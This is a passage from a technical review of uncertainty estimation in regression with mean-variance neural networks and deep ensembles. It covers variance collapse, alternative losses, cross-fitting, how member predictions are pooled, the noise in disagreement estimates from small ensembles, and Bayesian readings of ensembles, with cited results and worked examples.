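Some of the boundaries are sharp, so a small change in the penalty can turn a network that memorises its targets into one that predicts a constant. The penalty is therefore a second explanation for poor means. In Seitzer and colleagues' sine experiment, training got stuck before reaching a better solution. With a heavy penalty on the mean, however, a flat mean with a large variance can be the best solution to the penalised problem, in which case longer training won't help.

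Wong-Toi and colleagues recommend searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which always crossed the region of good settings in their experiments. With 20 candidate values for each setting, this means training 20 models instead of 400. The models found this way had a lower squared error for the mean than β-NLL on five of six datasets. Some of the gaps were very large, such as 0.01 against 340 on the Yacht dataset.

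That comparison probably makes their method look better than it is. They standardised the real datasets, so a squared error of 340 means missing by about 18 standard deviations of the target, and Seitzer and colleagues got no error near that size from β-NLL on Yacht. Something must have gone badly wrong in training the baseline. Their own method also did poorly on the Housing dataset, where its squared error was 1.22, while predicting the average for every house would give about 1.

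A successor from November 2025 supplies proofs. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, replace the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalise how steeply these change from one input to the next. Without any penalty, the loss has no finite minimum. Penalising only one of the two functions isn't enough either:

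- If only the precision pays for being steep, the mean can match every target. The precision can then rise without limit while staying flat, which costs nothing.
- If only the mean pays, it will usually still cross some of the targets, and the precision can spike wherever it does.

With penalties on both functions and an upper limit on the precision, a best solution exists. It may not be unique, so different training runs can reach different solutions.

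These results explain why penalising the mean alone doesn't reliably prevent collapse. They are harder to apply to a standard deep ensemble, because each network computes the mean and the variance from the same features. Penalising those features constrains both outputs, and only the weights of the two output units can be penalised separately.

### Separating the gradients

Another group of remedies changes how the two outputs affect each other in training. In faithful training, the mean and the shared features learn from squared error alone, and the Gaussian NLL trains only the variance output. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, write this as

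L = (y − μ)² + [½ log σ² + (y − [μ])²/(2σ²)]

where [μ] is again a constant for the gradients, and the second part updates only the weights of the variance output. The predicted variance can't harm the mean, because it has no influence on it. The price is that the shared features learn nothing about scatter unless it also helps to predict the mean. Jiang and colleagues chose a compromise for their own method. They let the variance part update the shared features as well, but multiply it by 0.1.

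Natural-parameter training keeps the Gaussian loss and changes what the network outputs. Instead of μ and σ², it outputs

η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²)

from which μ = −η₁/(2η₂) and σ² = −1/(2η₂). Rewriting the loss in these terms and differentiating gives

∂L/∂η₁ = μ − y

∂L/∂η₂ = μ² + σ² − y²

The predicted variance no longer divides the error. Because μ = σ²η₁, the same step in η₁ moves the mean further where the predicted variance is large, which reverses the imbalance.

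Neither change deals with collapse. Both methods still fit the variance to residuals from the training set, and those residuals still shrink as the mean overfits. Jordahn and colleagues' results for U0 show this clearly:

| Training method | Mean absolute error | NLL before rescaling | NLL after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, one variance for all molecules | 5.64 | – | −2.85 |
| Plain Gaussian NLL | 5.89 | 28.5 | −2.93 |
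| β-NLL | 5.48 | 30.1 | −2.86 |
| Natural parameters | 5.96 | 20.2 | −2.98 |
| Faithful | 5.62 | 27.2 | −2.32 |

Before rescaling, all four methods that learned a separate variance for each molecule were very overconfident. After rescaling, none was much better than using a single variance for every molecule, and faithful training was clearly worse. Faithful training also had a worse NLL than the plain loss on all nine other QM9 properties, which is consistent with the concern that features learned for the mean are poor for predicting the variance.

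### Fitting the variance on unseen residuals

The remaining option is to learn the variance from examples that did not train the mean, as Nix and Weigend did in the second phase of their 1994 procedure. Jordahn and colleagues adapted this idea to deep networks:

1. Train a network for the mean only, with squared error, and freeze it.
2. Run about 10,000 held-out molecules through it and record the features at each of several layers.
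3. For each layer, fit a simple variance output (a weighted sum of the features followed by a softplus) to the held-out targets with the Gaussian NLL.
4. Average the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean.

They call the last step an ensemble, but it isn't a deep ensemble because its members all share one mean.

On U0, this method reached a test NLL of −3.46, compared with −2.93 for the plain loss after rescaling. This difference of 0.53 means it gave the observed values about 1.7 times as much probability density, in the geometric average. The other methods used the same held-out molecules for rescaling, so this method had no data advantage. On a closely related energy, it beat them with as few as 200 held-out molecules.

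When Jordahn and colleagues used a single layer for U0, a middle layer gave an NLL of −3.37, better than the last layer's −0.84. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network closed this gap completely on 10 of the 13 prediction tasks in the study, as long as the network's regularisation was well chosen. So on most of the tasks, the last layer still contained information about the scatter, but in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

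The method also works on models that would take too much compute to retrain. UMA, which predicts the energies of atomic systems, was trained on more than 100 million examples. Its NLL on new molecules was 0.290 with one constant variance and −1.36 with the fitted variance outputs.

The method did worse than β-NLL on California Housing, with an NLL of 0.519 against 0.434. For the property U0, its fitted variances were also worse than the plain loss's at flagging molecules from a different dataset. A randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule had a higher predicted variance than a randomly chosen familiar one 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the plain loss. The plain loss did worse on several other properties, so neither method reliably detects unfamiliar molecules.

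Holding data back also leaves fewer examples for learning the mean. Cross-fitting largely avoids this. Regier's version, published in October 2026, splits the data into ten parts. For each part, a network learns the mean from the other nine and then predicts the targets in the part left out. This gives every example a residual from a network that did not train on it, and the variance network learns from all of these residuals.

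Regier's main test was a simulated problem with a known exact answer. A network trained on 10,000 examples had to predict a mean and a variance for each of 200 quantities at once. In the table, the ratio is the average squared error divided by the predicted variance, so 1 is ideal and values above 1 mean overconfidence. The NLL is the total over all 200 quantities.

| Training method | Ratio | NLL | Squared error of the mean |
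|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian NLL | 1.095 | 141.30 | 0.234 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1.082 | 140.41 | 0.233 |
| Squared error for the mean, NLL for the variance | 1.090 | 141.09 | 0.235 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | 128.42 | 0.212 |
| Exact answer | 1.000 | 122.84 | 0.200 |

Changing only the loss removed almost none of the overconfidence. The cross-fitted version in the table has an advantage because it averages three mean networks for each part, but with only one per part the ratio was still 0.994 and the NLL 133.92. Another test kept the same mean networks but switched the variance network back to residuals from examples those networks had trained on, and the ratio rose to 1.150. Since the means were identical, the residuals must have caused the difference.

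The benefit of cross-fitting depends on how scarce the data is. With 100,000 training examples, the gap in total NLL shrank from about 13 to about 1. With only two quantities to predict instead of 200, there was no gap. Most deep ensembles for regression predict a single number, so cross-fitting may make little difference to them when data is plentiful. It also multiplies the training work, taking about an hour instead of less than ten minutes on an image-reconstruction problem.

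### Is the loss to blame for poor means?

Jordahn and colleagues expected to see both failures but found only variance collapse. On most of their tasks, every loss, including the plain NLL, gave about the same error in the predicted mean. On U0, the plain NLL was about 4% worse than squared error, a far smaller gap than in the sine curve failure. They trained until the mean's error on held-out data stopped improving. They hypothesize that other researchers stop training when the validation NLL is best, which can happen while the mean is still improving, and then blame the loss for a mean that was undertrained.

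One of Regier's training runs partly supports this. The validation NLL was best at epoch 278 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the mean kept improving until epoch 337, while the calibration of the variances got steadily worse. Stopping at the best validation NLL therefore gives a less accurate mean but better-calibrated variances than training until epoch 337. But early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because a similar network trained on squared error reached a lower error than the jointly trained network did at any epoch.

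Early stopping can't explain the sine curve either, since 10 million updates did not produce a good fit. So Seitzer and colleagues' mechanism is real, but it doesn't always matter much. The size and design of the networks may be one reason. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks did better on the sine, and Jordahn and colleagues used large modern networks, which may develop useful features everywhere before the weights become too unequal. Neither study tested this explanation in isolation.

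A practical check is to train a second network on squared error alone and compare its predictions with the mean-variance network's means on held-out data. If the mean-variance network is clearly worse, the first remedy to try is longer training. If that doesn't help, the next is β-NLL, which takes little extra work. If the means agree but the held-out squared errors are much larger than the predicted variances, the problem is overfitting, and the variance should be fitted to held-out or cross-fitted residuals.

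### What has been tested in ensembles

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single networks, including Seitzer and colleagues' comparisons, the 2023 experiments on regularisation, and Jordahn and colleagues' results, where several variance outputs share one mean. Regier also tested the alternative losses only in single networks.

Jiang and colleagues used deep ensembles trained with β-NLL, faithful training and natural-parameter training as baselines for their own loss. They wanted to decide which air samples are worth an expensive laboratory analysis or simulation. On their main dataset, their full method improved R² (the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain) by 9.6% with 45.6% fewer labelled samples. This result doesn't show which loss gives an ensemble the best intervals, because the full method combines a new loss with a new rule for choosing samples, and R²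 measures the accuracy of the mean.

When Regier trained ensembles on the plain Gaussian loss, single networks were overconfident but the ensembles' predictions were too wide. On the problem with 200 quantities, a single network had a ratio of 1.095. Combining ten networks lowered the NLL from 141.30 to 134.79, but it also lowered the ratio to 0.890. Averaging made the mean more accurate, but each network's variance still reflected the larger errors of a single network, and disagreement between the networks widened the predictions further. On a harder simulated problem, the ratio fell from 1.505 for one network to 0.285 for ten.

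## How do several networks become one interval?

Pooling made Regier's predictions too wide, and the arithmetic of the pooling rule shows why.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2017. It gives the method as an algorithm, with five networks as the default:

1. Build M mean-variance networks of the same design, and give each one its own random starting weights.
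2. Train each network on the full training set with the Gaussian NLL, in its own random order of examples. The networks don't interact, so they can train at the same time.
3. For a new input x, run every network and collect the means μ₁, …, μ_M and the variances σ₁², …, σ_M².
4. Treat the M Gaussians as a mixture with equal weights, p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ N(y; μₘ, σₘ²).
5. Replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and read the interval from that.

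Each network was deliberately trained on the full training set. The usual way to make ensemble members differ was bagging, which trains each one on its own random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse in the paper's experiments. Random starting weights and random ordering of the training data made the networks differ enough without it.

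### Noise plus disagreement

To draw a value from the mixture, pick one member at random and then draw from its Gaussian. The mean of the mixture is therefore the average of the members' means, μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ. For a single member, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ², so the variance of the mixture is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

The average of μₘ² minus μ*² is the variance of the members' means, which gives

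σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The first term is the average noise variance and the second is the disagreement.

Suppose three members predict that a shipment will take 10, 12 and 14 days, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The pooled mean is 12. The average noise variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, and the disagreement between the means adds (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The total variance is 4.67, the standard deviation is 2.16, and the 90% interval is 12 ± 1.645 × 2.16, or 8.4 to 15.6 days.

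Adding the two terms is correct for the mixture, but it doesn't guarantee that the result matches the ensemble's real errors. For any target y,

(1/M) Σ (y − μₘ)² = (y − μ*)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the pooled mean plus the disagreement, so the pooled mean is at least as accurate as the members are on average. If each member's variance correctly matches its own expected squared error, the average noise variance already includes the disagreement. Pooling adds the disagreement again, so the pooled variance exceeds the expected squared error of the pooled mean by twice the disagreement.

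So pooling well-calibrated members makes the predictions too wide, and the total variance is right only if the members underestimate their own errors by enough to compensate. The three shipment forecasts do underestimate theirs, since they predicted an average squared error of 2 and the actual average will be at least 2.67 no matter when the shipment arrives.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found this effect in forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Its ensembles were more accurate than their members at every forecast range, but their NLL was not reliably better, particularly for forecasts less than three months ahead. The paper attributes this to averaging predictions that were already nearly calibrated.

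### What the single Gaussian hides

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian to make intervals easy to compute. The approximation loses little in the example. The mixture's central 90% interval runs from 8.9 to 16.1 days, compared with 8.4 to 15.6 for the Gaussian. The Gaussian interval contains 90.6% of the mixture's probability, but 7.3% lies above it and only 2.1% below.

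The approximation is much worse when the members form separate groups. Suppose three of five members predict 5 days for a new route and the other two predict 15, all with a standard deviation of half a day. The pooled Gaussian has a mean of 9 days and a variance of 24.25 (0.25 from noise and 24 from disagreement), so its 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 17.1 days. It puts 45% of its probability between 7 and 13 days, a range to which every member assigns almost no probability. Two short ranges, from 4.1 to 5.9 days and from 14.2 to 15.8 days, together contain 90% of the mixture's probability.

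The interval alone doesn't show the two groups, which anyone planning around the shipment would want to know about. The members' outputs are already available, so a user can plot them, or score and sample from the mixture directly.

Another option is to train the ensemble as a mixture from the start. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) reports large gains from this on some small datasets and none on others. On Yacht, its best variant had an NLL of 0.49, compared with 1.18 for a standard deep ensemble, but on Power plant both scored 2.79. Since the method changes the training as well as the final distribution, these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from replacing the single Gaussian.

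### Five members give a noisy estimate of disagreement

Different starting weights would have given five different means and so a different disagreement. Let v be the variance that the means would have across a very large number of networks. Imbalzano, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling*, worked out how a few members misstate it. If the means follow a Gaussian, the sum of their squared deviations from μ*, divided by v, has a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives the following figures for the disagreement in the recipe, which divides the sum by M:

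| Members | Average disagreement, as a share of v | Range in 90% of ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 3% to 200% |
| 5 | 80% | 14% to 190% |
| 10 | 90% | 33% to 169% |
| 32 | 97% | 60% to 141% |

The average is too low because the members' deviations are measured from their own mean, which lies closer to them than the mean of all possible networks does. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects this. In the shipment example, the correction raises the disagreement from 2.67 to 4 and widens the interval to 8.0 to 16.0 days. The recipe divides by M because it treats the members as the whole mixture rather than a sample from a larger one.

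Changing the divisor leaves most of the randomness in place. For a shipment with a noise variance of 2 and a v of 2.67, the 90% interval from five members would typically be between 5.1 and 8.7 days wide, depending only on the random seeds. The width varies less when the noise variance is much larger than the disagreement, because the total variance then hardly changes.

Weather forecasters face the same problem with small sets of simulations. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) corrects for it with the factor (N + 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of runs. For five runs the factor is 1.5, the product of 5/4, which corrects for dividing by N instead of N − 1 in the variance, and 6/5, which allows for the error in a mean of only five runs. This factor assumes that the real weather behaves like one more run. Deep ensembles don't meet the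 equivalent assumption, because the disagreement between their networks leaves out the noise in the target.

Small ensembles are a bigger problem when a calculation divides by the disagreement, as the NLL does when it includes no noise variance. The predictions of a few members sometimes nearly coincide by chance, which makes the result very large. Imbalzano and colleagues show that, when the disagreement is computed with the M − 1 divisor, the average of its reciprocal is (M − 1)/(M − 3) times the correct value. This factor is 2 for five members, 3 for four, and infinite for three. They therefore require at least four members for rescaling such an ensemble's uncertainties, and advise at least six when the members' predictions go into a further nonlinear calculation.

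### Which part of the recipe matters?

The recipe combines a learned variance with several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested these separately on small tabular datasets, using networks with a single hidden layer. They compared full ensembles with single mean-variance networks and with MSE ensembles, whose only uncertainty was disagreement. These are the test NLLs for seven of the datasets:

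| Dataset | 5 networks, MSE | 10 networks, MSE | 1 mean-variance network | 5 mean-variance networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

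On every dataset except Naval, one mean-variance network did far better than ten networks trained on squared error. Using five mean-variance networks instead of one helped much less. On Boston housing the gain was 0.14, smaller than the variation the paper reports between train–test splits.

The intervals of the MSE ensembles were also far too narrow. On Year Prediction MSD, a task of predicting a song's release year from its sound, the 80% intervals of a five-network MSE ensemble contained only 20% of the test targets. Assuming Gaussian errors, the predicted standard deviations were about five times too small. The mean-variance ensemble was well calibrated on the same data.

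Doubling the MSE ensemble to ten networks barely changed its RMSE but improved its NLL, probably because chance agreement among the networks does less damage with ten members. By Imbalzano and colleagues' formula, this alone should cut the squared-error part of the NLL to about 57% or 64% of its five-network value, depending on the divisor. On Boston housing, Concrete, Power plant and Protein, the NLL fell to between 56% and 63%. Adding more networks would have further reduced the effect of chance agreement, but could not have supplied the missing noise variance.

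Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that the results clearly demonstrate the effect of learning the variance, but a rough calculation suggests a weaker conclusion. The five-network MSE ensemble had an RMSE of 3.09 on Boston housing. Ignoring the networks' disagreement and giving every prediction a standard deviation of 3.09 would produce an average NLL of ½ log(2π × 3.09²) + ½, or about 2.55, the same as the single mean-variance network's score. The same calculation gives 3.16 on Concrete, slightly better than the single network's 3.22, and 1.90 on Energy, clearly worse than the single network's 1.61.

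This comparison slightly favors the constant variance because it uses the RMSE on the test data, but an RMSE from held-out data should be close. The ablation therefore shows that an ensemble needs some estimate of the noise. On several of these datasets, a constant variance would have done almost as well as one that depends on the input.

The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, meant to make the predictions smoother. For each example, it creates a second one with the same target by moving every input by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss, and the network trains on both. This made little difference to single networks on most of these datasets, changing the NLL from 2.55 to 2.57 on Boston housing and from 1.61 to 1.51 on Energy. On Naval, it worsened the NLL from −5.65 to −4.08. The five-network ensemble gave very similar results with and without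 adversarial training.

### A repeat on forest data

Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, repeated part of this comparison on a much larger problem. The task was to predict the density of plant matter above ground in Guaviare, a forested region of Colombia, from satellite data. They had about 144,000 laser measurements from space to learn from and test on, and they kept the test areas apart from the training areas. They trained five networks with the Gaussian NLL and five with squared error, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Coverage, measured on a logarithmic scale, was as follows:

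| Interval | Stated probability | NLL ensemble | MSE ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 71.4% | 41.8% |
| ± 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 90.5% | 69.8% |
| ± 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 96.5% | 82.3% |

The NLL ensemble was much better at every level, and its means were slightly more accurate, with an R² of 0.734 against 0.712. But it was not well calibrated, because its 68% intervals were a little too wide and its 95% intervals were too narrow. No single rescaling can correct both. A Gaussian doesn't fit these errors well because large misses are too common.

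Young and Keshav also divided each error by its stated standard deviation. The resulting values should have a standard deviation of 1, but theirs had 1.76 for the NLL ensemble and 10.26 for the MSE ensemble. The 10.26 exaggerates how narrow the typical MSE interval was. In fact, 41.8% of targets fell within one stated standard deviation of the prediction, whereas only about 8% would have if every stated standard deviation had been ten times too small. A minority of extreme cases must therefore account for much of the 10.26, and chance agreement among the five networks would produce such cases.

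They conclude that training with the Gaussian NLL is necessary for reasonable uncertainty estimates. Their results support this for ensembles that would otherwise rely only on disagreement between networks. But they did not test an MSE ensemble with a constant noise variance or a single mean-variance network, so their results don't show how much of the improvement required an input-dependent variance or how much came from the ensemble.

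### What do the extra networks add?

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) examines how much ensembling contributes in graph neural networks, which work on connected data, such as molecules or road networks, and combine information from neighbouring points. On three regression datasets, using five mean-variance networks instead of one typically raised the predicted probability density at the test targets by about 5%, and by roughly 14% in the best case.

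To find the source of these gains, they kept the ensemble's mean but replaced its variance with either the average noise variance, which leaves out disagreement between members, or the variance of one randomly chosen member. On two of the three datasets, both substitutes gave almost the same NLL as the full ensemble, so nearly all the benefit there came from the more accurate mean. This was less true on the third dataset, Chameleon. Calibration error rose on two datasets when they went from one network to five, even though the NLL improved.

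Their ensembles also did not correct a badly overconfident variance. On the PEMS traffic-speed dataset, a single network had an NLL of 2.51 and an ensemble of five had 2.39, while a constant Gaussian that did not depend on the inputs had 1.37.

Graph networks may be an unfavourable case, since Vieira and colleagues found unusually little disagreement between members. The older tabular results are harder to attribute to the mean. On Boston housing, the five-network ensemble had a better NLL than the single network but a slightly worse RMSE (3.28 against 3.17). Averaging the members' predictions can't make the RMSE worse than the members' average RMSE, so the difference must come from chance or from a difference in training.

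### How many networks are enough?

If networks differ only through independent random choices, the expected squared error of the pooled mean is A + v/M, where A is the error that would remain with infinitely many networks. Two networks therefore give 50% of the possible improvement over a single network, five give 80% and ten give 90%.

A classification result from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues follows this pattern closely. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.867 with two, 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Two networks gave 54% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 88%. The formula gives 56% and 89%, although it describes squared error. Vieira and colleagues found almost identical results with five and ten graph networks.

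Estimating disagreement takes more members, as the chi-square ranges suggest. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) tested increasing numbers of members on five datasets of atomic systems. Its ensembles take less compute than deep ensembles because their members share most of their weights. Averaged over three training runs, the uncertainty metrics settled at about 32 members, although on one dataset some runs were poorly calibrated even with 64. Five networks are probably enough when noise dominates the total variance, but their disagreement is a weak basis for ranking individual inputs.

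### What it costs

An ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation of a single network, both to train and to make each prediction, and M times the storage. Gillis and Trappenberg note that five networks are common, with diminishing returns beyond that, and that even a factor of five can be prohibitive for large models. Running the networks in parallel shortens the wait, but it saves neither computation nor storage, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for models that stand in for engineering simulations.

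The variance output adds very few weights, but it can lengthen training. In the biomass study, training five networks took 1,435 seconds on average with the Gaussian NLL and 928 seconds with squared error, though both times varied a lot between runs.

Users who have enough compute to train an ensemble but not to run every network for each prediction have two options. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains one smaller model to imitate the ensemble. Vieira and colleagues suggest keeping only the network that does best on validation data, because their best single networks sometimes came close to the full ensemble. The second option discards the disagreement between networks, so it makes sense only where that disagreement contributed little to the uncertainty estimate.

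## Why do networks that differ only in random initialisation disagree?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights only in ways that affect its predictions on the training data. Components of the weights that don't affect these predictions keep their random starting values, which differ between ensemble members. In a linear model, the resulting disagreement can be calculated exactly.

### A linear model

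Suppose all the shipments in a company's records weigh one tonne but travel different distances. A model predicts how many days later than average a shipment will arrive:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is the distance beyond the average, in hundreds of kilometres, and x₂ is the weight beyond one tonne. In the records, x₂ is always zero. A step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, is

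w ← w + 2η Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) xᵢ

Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. The second coordinate of every training input is zero, so w₂ never changes, while w₁ converges to the same least-squares value from any starting point.

If each member draws its starting weights from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the trained members share w₁ but keep their own starting w₂. The variance of their predictions is s²x₂². For a shipment three tonnes heavier than usual, the predictions have a standard deviation of 6 days if s = 2 and 0.6 days if s = 0.2.

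The same holds for any number of weights. If P is the projection onto the span of the training inputs, the disagreement at x is s²‖(I − P)x‖². Since N examples span at most N directions, a model with more weights than examples always has some directions in which training does not change the weights.

Disagreement in this model is zero at the training inputs and grows as x moves away from them in shipment weight, which is why people read it as a sign of ignorance. But the records don't affect how fast it grows. If each extra tonne really adds 4 days, the ensemble with s = 0.2 is badly overconfident about heavy shipments. Distance from the data also doesn't always produce disagreement, since all members give the same prediction for a one-tonne shipment that travels 1,000 km farther than any in the records.

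A penalty on large parameters removes even the useful disagreement. It shrinks w₂ a little at every step in every ensemble member, so after enough training all the members predict that extra weight has no effect.

### The noise that all members share

Suppose the records contain four shipments, two at x₁ = −1 and two at x₁ = 1, and the noise variance is 4. The least-squares estimate of w₁ then has a variance of 4/4 = 1 across the sets of records the company might have collected. At x₁ = 2, the prediction would typically have differed by about 2 days if the company had recorded a different set of four shipments. The members still make the same prediction there, because they all fitted the same four arrival times.

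Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, measured this omission in mean-variance networks. They fitted random forests to standard datasets and treated the forests' outputs as the true mean and noise variance, so that they could draw new targets. They compared the variance of the predicted means across 50 networks trained on the same targets with the variance across 50 networks each trained on newly drawn targets.

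| Simulation | Variance, same targets | Variance, new targets | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 1.52 | 2.44 | 38% |
| Concrete | 6.45 | 13.03 | 50% |
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.92 | 46% |
| Kin8nm | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 37% |

In a similar simulation based on the Protein dataset, noise in the targets contributed most of the variance with fewer than 5,000 training examples. Its contribution was still significant with much more data.

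A second error partly offsets this one. Disagreement measures how much individual members vary, but the ensemble predicts their average, which varies less. On Concrete, the average of five members has a variance of about 6.58 + 6.45/5 = 7.87, where 6.58 is the part due to the targets. This is not far above the disagreement of 6.45. On Boston housing, the average has a variance of about 1.22, which is below the disagreement of 1.52. The disagreement averaged over inputs can therefore be about the right size by coincidence, even though it is too large at some inputs and too small at others.

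### Deep networks reach different functions

Unlike the linear model, a deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and its starting weights influence which solution training reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reached test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. To measure how different the solutions were, they compared the trained networks' weights and counted how often two networks gave the same image different labels.

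Fort and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights ended up with almost unrelated weights and made clearly different predictions. Snapshots from a single training run made much more similar predictions. The different weights alone would be weak evidence of disagreement, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but none of the predictions.

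They also tried to create variety around a single trained network by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random units (dropout), or sampling weights from Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The sampled weights were sometimes far from the original, but the predictions stayed similar. The table shows the average divergence among five sets of predictions on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that the networks had not trained on. Zero means identical predictions.

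| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent starting weights | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

These solutions can be connected. Fort and colleagues built a curved path between two trained networks along which accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions gradually changed. Many networks can therefore be about equally accurate and still give different answers on individual images.

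The experiments show why random starting weights produce variety, but not whether they produce the right amount. Two networks that were each 90% accurate and made unrelated errors would label about 19% of images differently. The independently trained networks disagreed less often than that. All the experiments used image classification, so they don't measure how much predicted means differ between networks in regression.

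### Starting weights, data order and resampling

Members of a deep ensemble also see the training examples in different orders. When Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order separately, each change produced different predictions, but changing the starting weights had the larger effect. The order mattered more at high learning rates. Two runs with the same starting weights and the same order were identical on Google's TPU chips, but on graphics processors they gave different predictions, presumably because tiny rounding differences grew during training.

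Bagging also varies the data. A resample of N examples misses any particular one with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N, so it contains about 63% of the distinct examples on average. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) tested whether bagging reduces accuracy because of the missing examples or the duplicates. Networks trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, 63% of the training set, lost a similar amount of accuracy, so the missing examples were the main problem.

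This explains why bagging made the 2017 ensembles worse. The members already differed because of their starting weights, so they gained little from the variety bagging added, and each lost over a third of its distinct training examples. Later results mostly agree. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reported no improvement from bagging, and in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) bagged ensembles did worse in every experiment. In Sluijterman and colleagues' regression simulations, bagging often raised the RMSE by about 20%.

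But bagging does vary the noise that each member fits, which random starting weights cannot do. Sluijterman and colleagues found a way to add this variation without discarding data:

1. Train a standard deep ensemble, and save a copy of each member 70% of the way through training.
2. Draw new targets for the training inputs from the Gaussians that the member predicts.
3. Repeat the last 30% of training from the saved copy, using the new targets.
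4. Add the average squared change in the predictions to the variance of the pooled mean.

Restarting late keeps the retrained network close to its original solution, so the change mostly reflects the new targets. The predicted means still come from the original members, so accuracy is unaffected.

They tested the method with 80% confidence intervals, which are meant to contain the true mean rather than a new observation, and measured coverage separately at each input. On the Concrete dataset, the typical gap between actual coverage and 80% was 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for a standard deep ensemble and 57 for bagging. For 80% prediction intervals, the gap fell only from 12 points to 9, since noise accounts for much of their width. The method adds 30% to the training computation and doubles the number of networks to run for each prediction.

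### Is disagreement a Bayesian posterior?

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data are seen. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well, and the analysis averages predictions over the posterior. A deep ensemble also averages predictions, using several sets of weights that fit well. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Wilson and Izmailov (2020) with formalising the view that the ensemble's average approximates the Bayesian one, but note that the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches.

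In the linear model, the two can be compared directly. Take a prior with the same standard deviation as the starting weights, s = 2, and the four recorded shipments with a known noise variance of 4. The posterior variance is 1/(4/4 + 1/4) = 0.8 for w₁ and stays at 4 for w₂. These are the standard deviations of the predicted mean, in days:

| Method | 200 km farther | 3 tonnes heavier |
|---|---|---|
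| Bayesian posterior | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Random starting weights | 0 | 6.0 |
| Random starting weights, penalty on large weights | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised priors | 1.8 | 6.0 |

If the arrival times had contained no noise, random starting weights alone would have reproduced the posterior. Because the times are noisy, the spread from random starting weights does not include the uncertainty about the effect of distance.

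*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes and builds on randomised priors, a method that corrects this with two changes to training. Each member fits targets with its own added random noise, and a penalty pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In a linear model with Gaussian noise of known variance, the members are then exact samples from the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a similar method, anchored ensembling. Both methods still depend on s, which is now explicitly the width of the prior.

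Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, identify assumptions that give the standard recipe a Bayesian interpretation. Adding a penalty on large weights to the Gaussian NLL is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior on the weights, and each trained member then sits at a local peak of the posterior. Replacing the posterior with equally weighted spikes at these peaks gives exactly the usual formula for pooling the members' predictions.

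Hoffmann and Elster call this a crude approximation because a spike has no width. It can fail badly, as the linear model shows. With the penalty, the posterior has only one peak, so all members reach it and agree everywhere, even though the data still provide no information about heavy shipments.

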